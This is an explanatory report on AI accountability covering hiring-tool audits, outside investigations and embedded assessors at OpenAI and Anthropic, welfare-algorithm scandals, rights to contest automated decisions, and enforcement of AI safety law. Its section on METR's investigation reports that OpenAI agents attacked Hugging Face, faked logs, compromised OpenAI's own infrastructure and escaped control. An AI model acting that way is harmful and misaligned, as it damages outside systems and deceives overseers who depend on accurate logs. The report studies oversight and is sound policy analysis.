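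The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and go on using the tool without breaching this law, although other discrimination law still applies.

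For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may be ignoring them. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

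A regulator could find out by asking, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

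Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software played a part. The gap between one case and 17 is more worrying because the department had examined those companies, which suggests that it lacked competence as well as information. Gujarat's regulator had real powers but received false reports, while New York's received hardly any reports and did little to look for them.

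### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine

No law required an outside audit of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI chose to admit Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. The three researchers published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

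The researchers planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together from 26 June to 13 July. Most of the work concerned the last week, which Greenblatt notes OpenAI had defined as the incident.

METR's statement of scope, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, also excludes earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how far its security had failed. They also could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

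These terms let the researchers examine the agents' conduct but very little of the company's. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and a public overseer would want to know who heard about it and why testing continued. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". The work was an "investigation", as the report's title says, and not an audit, because OpenAI had made no claim for the researchers to check and nobody had set a standard for judging its conduct.

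The researchers also had far more material than three people could read. About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, so the team relied on AI models to go through the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case the AI-written analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious, and the team caught this only on review. Future examiners will probably depend on AI tools even more, and they should be able to choose tools that the company under examination did not build.

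Even so, the report was useful. It revealed the faked logs, which bear on whether California's law required a report. METR was also open about the limits and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The weakness was in the terms, on which OpenAI had the final say.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months, with some of the access its staff have. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals.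 One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, and its terms vary by assessor.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
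| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Veto over conclusions | None | No general veto, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Right to describe the limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

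Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But the company kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and this power proved very important.

Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

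Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who worries about an AI race. But readers must still take the verdict largely on trust. METR could at least acknowledge this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

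OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot's access is not comparable. For six weeks, Transluce's staff may study a handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve each staff member, though it pays neither them nor Transluce.

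The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most consequential restriction. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could not tell the public until OpenAI released the model or agreed to disclosure. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. This arrangement comes closer than the others to giving the findings to somebody who can act on them, but the committee belongs to the organisation under examination.

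Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, but the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined. This rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing gossip, but it also lets OpenAI block some testimony when the records are poor.

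Assessors' contact with staff is also limited. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about safety is unlikely to tell Apollo if OpenAI must be involved first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

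The other two agreements show that companies can use the same label for very different arrangements. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems right. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is not much of a check on the company.

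Delaying publication of assessors' findings is easier to justify than vetoing it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That period needs a fixed end, like any other restriction on disclosure.

### Access that depends on consent

In all these arrangements, the company decides which examiners to admit, if any, and what they may see. Refusing payment removes one of the pressures that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but the other remains, because a company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR's critical findings about Anthropic are some evidence that evaluators can resist this pressure, but they are weak evidence about the system as a whole, since nobody can count the questions that evaluators dropped during negotiations.

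Consent also affects which companies outsiders examine. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside those companies. A developer with worse controls could stay out of such an assessment without legal penalty. The auditors that were promised under the White House accord would not solve this, because the companies hire them.

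There is still a good case for consent. METR got more access to Anthropic by agreement than New York City's regulator got to employers under a binding law, and it did so within months. Voluntary work also lets examiners learn what to ask for before a legislature writes it into law. Transluce plans to document its conditions against a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and a future law could start from such a standard. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

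Problems arise when the company and the examiner want different things. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records about the attack from OpenAI "to little avail". A voluntary evaluator in that position can publish a complaint or leave. A statutory examiner could demand the May logs, interview engineers without the company's permission and report a refusal to an authority that can punish it. The FRONTIER bill's licensed verifiers would be a step toward such an examiner.

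Such a law would need enough examiners. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies want to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. If every frontier developer needed its own team, with a waiting period before anyone could move to a rival, there might be far too few competent people to examine all the models.

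## Contestability: what an affected person can do

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an algorithmic decision and have it corrected. Even if an auditor finds that a benefits system decides 98 of every 100 claims correctly, a parent whose claim is one of the other two still needs that ability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) observed that ethical guidelines on AI increasingly ask for contestability without explaining what the process should look like.

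In practice, a person can successfully challenge a decision only if they know that an algorithm played a part in it and have reasons for the decision that are specific enough to dispute. They must then reach someone with the power to change the decision, and obtain a remedy, such as a refund or a fresh decision, while it can still help.

Transparency to the public helps with the first step but does not complete it. Anyone can learn from a register that a council scores benefit claims, but a claimant cannot learn from it which entry in her file raised her score. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) therefore treats contesting a decision as a separate right, though one that depends on transparency. Audits can find patterns across thousands of cases that no claimant could see, but an auditor usually has no power to reopen an individual claim. An appeal can correct one claim while leaving the fault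 in place for everyone else.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped many parents' childcare benefit and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over very small mistakes. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) traces the false accusations to an algorithm meant to detect cheating by parents. DutchNews' *Childcare benefits affair recovery operation is ‘stuck’* (2022) reported that dual nationals apparently faced extra scrutiny and that a minister admitted the tax office had a problem with institutional racism.

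The algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, but it did not set the penalty. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit. The highest administrative court upheld that reading for years. It has since apologised to the victims (DutchNews, 2026). Parents could see the demand for money but not the risk score behind the investigation, so they could not dispute why the office had singled them out. Judges had the power to help the parents who reached court, but believed that the law left no room to do so.

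The remedy has been slow and imprecise. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, counts 69,577 applicants by the end of 2025. The government recognised 43,753 of them as wronged and awarded each at least €30,000. About 14,740 of these parents, a third of those recognised, had failed a quick first check. They were recognised only in a fuller review, where officials had more time and information and parents had more opportunity to explain what had happened to them.

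That looks like strong evidence that checking a file is a poor substitute for hearing the person, though it is weaker if the fuller review was too generous. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found, from seven insiders and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims. If NRC is right, the official total is a poor measure of how many people the tax office harmed. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (July 2026), the junior finance minister responsible told parliament that the reports had rightly raised questions.

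### How Robodebt outlived hundreds of adverse rulings

Robodebt, Australia's income-averaging scheme, miscalculated the fortnightly income of people with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Averaging spreads this into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. She owes nothing, because she reported her income truthfully and Australian law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

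A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes failures from the first letter onwards. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. Many went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

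If someone did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. By 27 January 2017 it had done this to 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. To disprove a debt, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

Some people nevertheless reached a tribunal and won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned income averaging, against about 114 that accepted it. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Contestability worked for the people in those cases,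 because the department followed the tribunal's directions on each debt, but it continued to average everyone else's income.

It could do so because the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal would have moved a case to a higher tier, which usually publishes. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against appealing, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read one of the key rulings.

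Robodebt did not exploit a gap in the law. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the social security legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, a senior official intentionally misled the inquiry, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised or acted on it.

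Two Federal Court cases finally forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. The second was settled in 2019, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A binding rule had protected all of them from the start, but enforcing it required each person to notice the error and challenge it, and the department could lose those challenges one at a time without changing its method.

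Australia has since replaced the tribunal. According to Kyrou, the new tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers and publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can issue decisions that other members must take into account. Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes that the department could still have avoided a panel decision by settling. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In March 2026, Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

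### SyRI and the people who never knew

SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, had the legal basis that Robodebt lacked, because parliament wrote it into law from 2014. The system linked records from several public bodies and awarded points for each sign of possible fraud. People who scored above a threshold could become the subject of a risk report after an analyst checked the result. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including records of tax, housing, debts and education, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. DutchNews' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reported that four local authorities had used it, only in what the government called problem districts.

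The first step failed here because nobody told people that they were the subject of a risk report. They could ask whether the register of reports held one about them, but few would have had a reason to. Even someone who did ask could not have learned which indicators had counted against them, because the government kept the model secret. The court found it difficult to see how such a person could defend themselves.

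On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify linking data in this way. It found a risk that SyRI would discriminate against poorer people or immigrants, but did not find that it had done so. It also found that outsiders could not verify whether the safeguards were adequate. A more open system might therefore pass the same test.

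Because the case concerned the legislation itself, the court did not have to establish how many people SyRI had flagged or wait for one of them to come forward. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* lists the claimants as several interest groups and two private individuals, joined by a trade union federation.

### Rights to an explanation and a human review

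European and Colorado law now gives individuals some of what the victims of these schemes lacked.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing | Usually human review and a chance to respond and contest | May 2018 |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | An adverse decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person made it | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice probably December 2027, with the high-risk rules |
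| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An automated tool materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, an explanation, correction of data and human review | January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it |

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could avoid it by saying that its clerk had made the decision, and a credit agency by saying that it had only calculated a score. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders give it a determining role in granting credit. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, more than five years after the regulation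 took effect. The ruling still doesn't cover a score that a clerk actually weighs against other evidence, and a rejected borrower can rarely tell how much weight the clerk gave it.

A second case settled what counts as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be more useful to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

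If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible answer to the secrecy objection, because the company no longer judges its own claim. But using the right can take persistence. The customer in this case already had a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and was back in court to find out what the company had to hand over.

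Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the problem with "solely", since it covers decisions in which a person had the final say. But it is weaker in that it provides an explanation and no right to a new decision. A refused applicant would have to use the explanation in an appeal under another law.

Colorado's original AI Act, signed in 2024, went further than either European right because it would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination even if no one complained. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the law drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, after which the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending. The original never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original's start date of 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

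DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law still gives people rights they can use once they face a decision, and Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that companies must keep records for three years. Someone refused a flat because of a wrong entry in her file may be nearly as well off as under the old law, but a person who loses out through a slight bias in the scoring is much worse off, because she has no wrong entry to correct.

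### Harms that no single person can contest

Suppose a hiring filter selects 20 per cent of men and 18 per cent of equally qualified women for interview. It rejects 82 of every 100 women, and 80 of those would still have been rejected at the men's rate. A rejected woman therefore has only about a 1 in 41 chance of having been rejected because of the bias. Even if she received notice, a clear explanation and a careful human review, they would be unlikely to reveal anything wrong.

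If 100,000 women apply, they lose 2,000 interviews because of the filter. An examiner would need the records of about 6,000 applicants of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap this small at the usual level of statistical significance. No applicant is in a position to collect and test those records, so somebody else has to do it. New York City's bias audit would not flag the gap, because the impact ratio is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9, above the 0.8 warning level.

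Collective action can supply some of what individuals lack. Under the GDPR, a non-profit organisation can complain on a person's behalf, and member states may let it act without being asked. The AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority. The groups that brought the SyRI case had lawyers and time, and did not need to find a victim who had seen a risk report, although they still had to know that SyRI existed.

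Collective redress can also reach people who would never have claimed. The Dutch government decided in 2024 to refund more than 10,000 students over discriminatory fraud checks, according to a listing on NL Times' *benefits scandal* page. However, paying everyone the same amount is quick but inaccurate, while assessing each person's loss can take years. The latest Robodebt settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026, lets people choose between the two. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not begin until mid-2028. Only people who registered in time can receive either payment, which excludes those who missed the notice.

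Unlike individuals and campaign groups, regulators can demand records before anyone complains. A regulator could have asked Robodebt's managers for a random sample of debts and compared each with the person's payslips. The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry shows the risk of relying on officials' explanations. The royal commission recommended stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information and a legal duty on departments to assist. Those powers matter more than the number of complaints a regulator receives, because the people with the best grounds for complaint may not know they have them.

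Contestability helps even less against a risk that everyone bears. A developer that tests a hacking model behind weak containment makes no decision about any particular person, so the rights in the table, which all depend on such a decision, never apply. Every hospital patient and bank customer whose records the model might reach bears a small share of the risk, too small for any of them to challenge even if they heard about the test. A lawsuit against the developer would generally have to wait until somebody was harmed, so stopping the test would fall to a public authority that can act without a complaint.

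## What makes a duty enforceable

An authority that wants to stop a dangerous test needs a legal duty it can enforce, but lawmakers can write a duty into a statute and leave out something needed to enforce it. Suppose a law required only that AI developers test hacking models "safely". An inspector who found such a model connected to the internet would struggle to prove a breach, because the company could produce an expert who thought the connection safe enough.

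### The parts of a duty

A more precise rule might require a model to have no route to the internet whenever its developer turns off its safeguards for a hacking test. The developer bears this duty, and turning off the safeguards triggers it. The beneficiaries are the owners of outside systems that the model might attack, and the law has to specify whether they can sue or must rely on an official to enforce the duty. The standard is that the model has no route to the internet, which an engineer can check.

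Enforcing the duty takes evidence, such as network logs, and an investigator who can demand them and question staff. If the investigator proves a breach, a penalty punishes the developer and gives others a reason to comply. A remedy addresses the danger or the damage, for instance through an order to disconnect the model or pay for a victim's repairs. Without a remedy, the developer could pay its fine and leave the model connected.

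To be enforceable, a duty needs both a clear standard and a remedy for breaches. A heavy penalty cannot make up for a missing standard. New York City's hiring law requires a yearly audit but sets no pass mark, so an employer cannot fail it. Australia's Robodebt scheme broke a clear legal standard, but each tribunal ruling corrected only one person's debt.

### Publishing a plan, following it and reaching a level of safety

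AI laws differ most in the standard they set. A duty to publish a safety plan is the easiest to enforce, because an official can check for the plan on the company's website. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because a company can meet it by publishing a plan that commits it to very little.

A duty to follow the published plan takes more work to enforce, because somebody has to compare the company's conduct with the plan. The company also still writes the standard, so a developer that promises monthly containment checks and misses one has broken the law, while one that promises checks "as appropriate" and never makes any may not have. This gives company lawyers a reason to delete firm promises. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER bill discourage this a little by requiring a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but neither stops a developer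 from lowering its own standard.

A duty to reach a given level of safety means the company no longer chooses how safe to be. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in September in which groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause called for the government to impose such a duty through binding standards for advanced AI. They argued that companies cannot be trusted to write the rules that protect the public.

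It is hard to set a risk limit that anyone can measure. A law could forbid models with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody knows how to calculate that chance, so a trial would become a dispute between experts. A regulator would do better to begin with narrower standards that an examiner can check, such as a sealed test network, logs that a model cannot alter and a working way to shut the model down. A court could tell whether a company had met these standards, although meeting them would not prove the model safe.

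### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

A dispute over OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 shows how a duty to follow one's own plan works in practice. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, called the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each kind. Each tier has its own precautions.

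In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project’s founder, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules but must then follow them.

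OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices align with specific regulatory requirements. Under the older framework, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for hacking ability.

That answer is only partial. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's escaped agents had just demonstrated. If OpenAI never made that assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it made one and kept it private, it has a different problem, because SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. OpenAI's best defence may be the exact wording of the framework,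 or the computation threshold if any of the three models fell below it. The complaint is a campaign group's reading of the law, and no court had tested it when Forlini reported it.

The Midas Project could base its accusation on public documents alone because OpenAI's framework promised something specific and outsiders could see that it was missing. If the framework had been vaguer, the group would have had nothing to find. But the group can't sue for the penalty itself, since only California's attorney general can do that.

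The size of the penalty is also uncertain. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Three releases might count as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. A stricter count would treat each of the four missing tiers in each release as a separate violation, for a total of twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million.

### What a fine has to outweigh

Economists who study deterrence compare the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty:

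expected penalty = chance of being fined × size of the fine

A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. The chance of being fined for a breach is usually much lower than the chance of the breach being noticed. If the chance that anyone notices is 50 per cent, the chance that the evidence then holds up is 60 per cent, and the chance that the authorities then choose to sue is 50 per cent, the chance of a fine is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 per cent.

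A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $20 billion a year, or about $1.67 billion a month. It can release a new model a month early by skipping a test that the law requires. If the model raises that month's revenue by 12 per cent, or $200 million, and half of that is left after running costs, the developer gains $100 million by breaking the rule. The table compares three maximum fines, treating a euro as a dollar.

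| Fine | Maximum | Expected penalty at a 15% chance | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | $150,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $13.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU: 3% of worldwide turnover | $600 million | $90 million | About 17% |

Even if the authorities caught every breach, the single fine would take back only 1 per cent of the gain, and the daily fine would take back nearly all of it. Only the EU's fine is large enough to deter this company, but it would narrowly fail to do so if the chance of being caught were 15 per cent.

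These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the head start were worth only $10 million, 90 days of daily fines would be enough. Over 90 days, the daily fine is also harsher than the EU's for any company with a turnover below $3 billion, because 3 per cent of $3 billion is $90 million. Daily fines add up only while a breach continues. A company that fails to file a report commits a new breach each day until it files, but a court might treat one false statement as a single violation.

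These calculations also leave out lawsuits, lost customers and staff resigning in protest, which can deter a company even when the fine is small for it. But a rush to release weakens deterrence, because a developer may value a month's lead far above a month's profit if it expects the whole market to go to whichever company reaches some capability first.

Up to a point, raising the chance of a fine deters violations as effectively as raising its size. Better logs, more inspectors and protection for whistleblowers would make detection more likely, but even certain detection would not make a fine capped at $1 million matter to a company of this size. A regulator could also order the developer to withdraw the model for a month, which would cancel the head start. But only companies that get caught would face such an order, so the law would still need a fine.

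### The FRONTIER bill, part by part

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. As introduced, the bill has provisions under almost every heading and goes further than SB 53 on most of them.

| Part | SB 53's duty to follow a framework | FRONTIER bill, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Large frontier developers | Three tiers of developer, with more duties at each |
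| Beneficiary | The public, who cannot sue for a breach | The same |
| Standard | The developer's own framework | The same, with minimum contents set by regulation |
| Trigger | Whatever the framework specifies | New models, incidents, internal use and fixed dates |
| Evidence | Published documents and reports to the state | Also yearly audits and, for the largest developers, verifiers' reports |
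| Investigator | The attorney general, under general powers | Private auditors and verifiers, with no new subpoena power for the regulator |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Remedy | None in the penalty clause | Court orders to comply, and emergency suspension |

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a framework, hire a third party each year to audit whether they had followed it, and register with the Under Secretary. They would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

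The bill's wording on incidents is much better than California's. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face attack fell outside this definition if at least one of the models was above the computation threshold. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a model that fills in the wrong visa form has made a mistake but is still under control.

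The July text set no standard for containing a model during a test, and reporting escapes does not prevent them. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add such a provision after the attack.

More officials could enforce the duties than in California. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could the attorney general of any state that opted in to receive reports. This raises the chance of a fine, because a state such as Oregon might still sue a developer that a federal official preferred to leave alone. However, a state's case has to wait while a federal case over the same violations is under way, and it can resume only if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

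### What licensed verifiers could and could not require

The very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess whether a developer's framework and precautions are good enough, while a compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad result. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments, for example after an incident.

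After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate. If the verifier finds them inadequate, the bill does not plainly require the developer to do more. The penalties apply to failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, or missing or falsifying a report. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap, but a court could read that phrase as a rule for verifiers.

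The list of subsections that carry a penalty also probably contains a drafting error. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which imposes no duty on developers, and omits the next one, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. Under this wording, a very large developer that destroyed those records might escape the fine.

The standard that verifiers apply is more troubling. The bill calls a developer's precautions acceptable if the anticipated benefits of the model outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer forecasts $200 billion in benefits from a model with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the scale of figure that US agencies use, the expected loss is:

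1/1,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

The model passes easily. Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit. Most of the million people in this example would have had no say in the risk and received none of the $200 billion.

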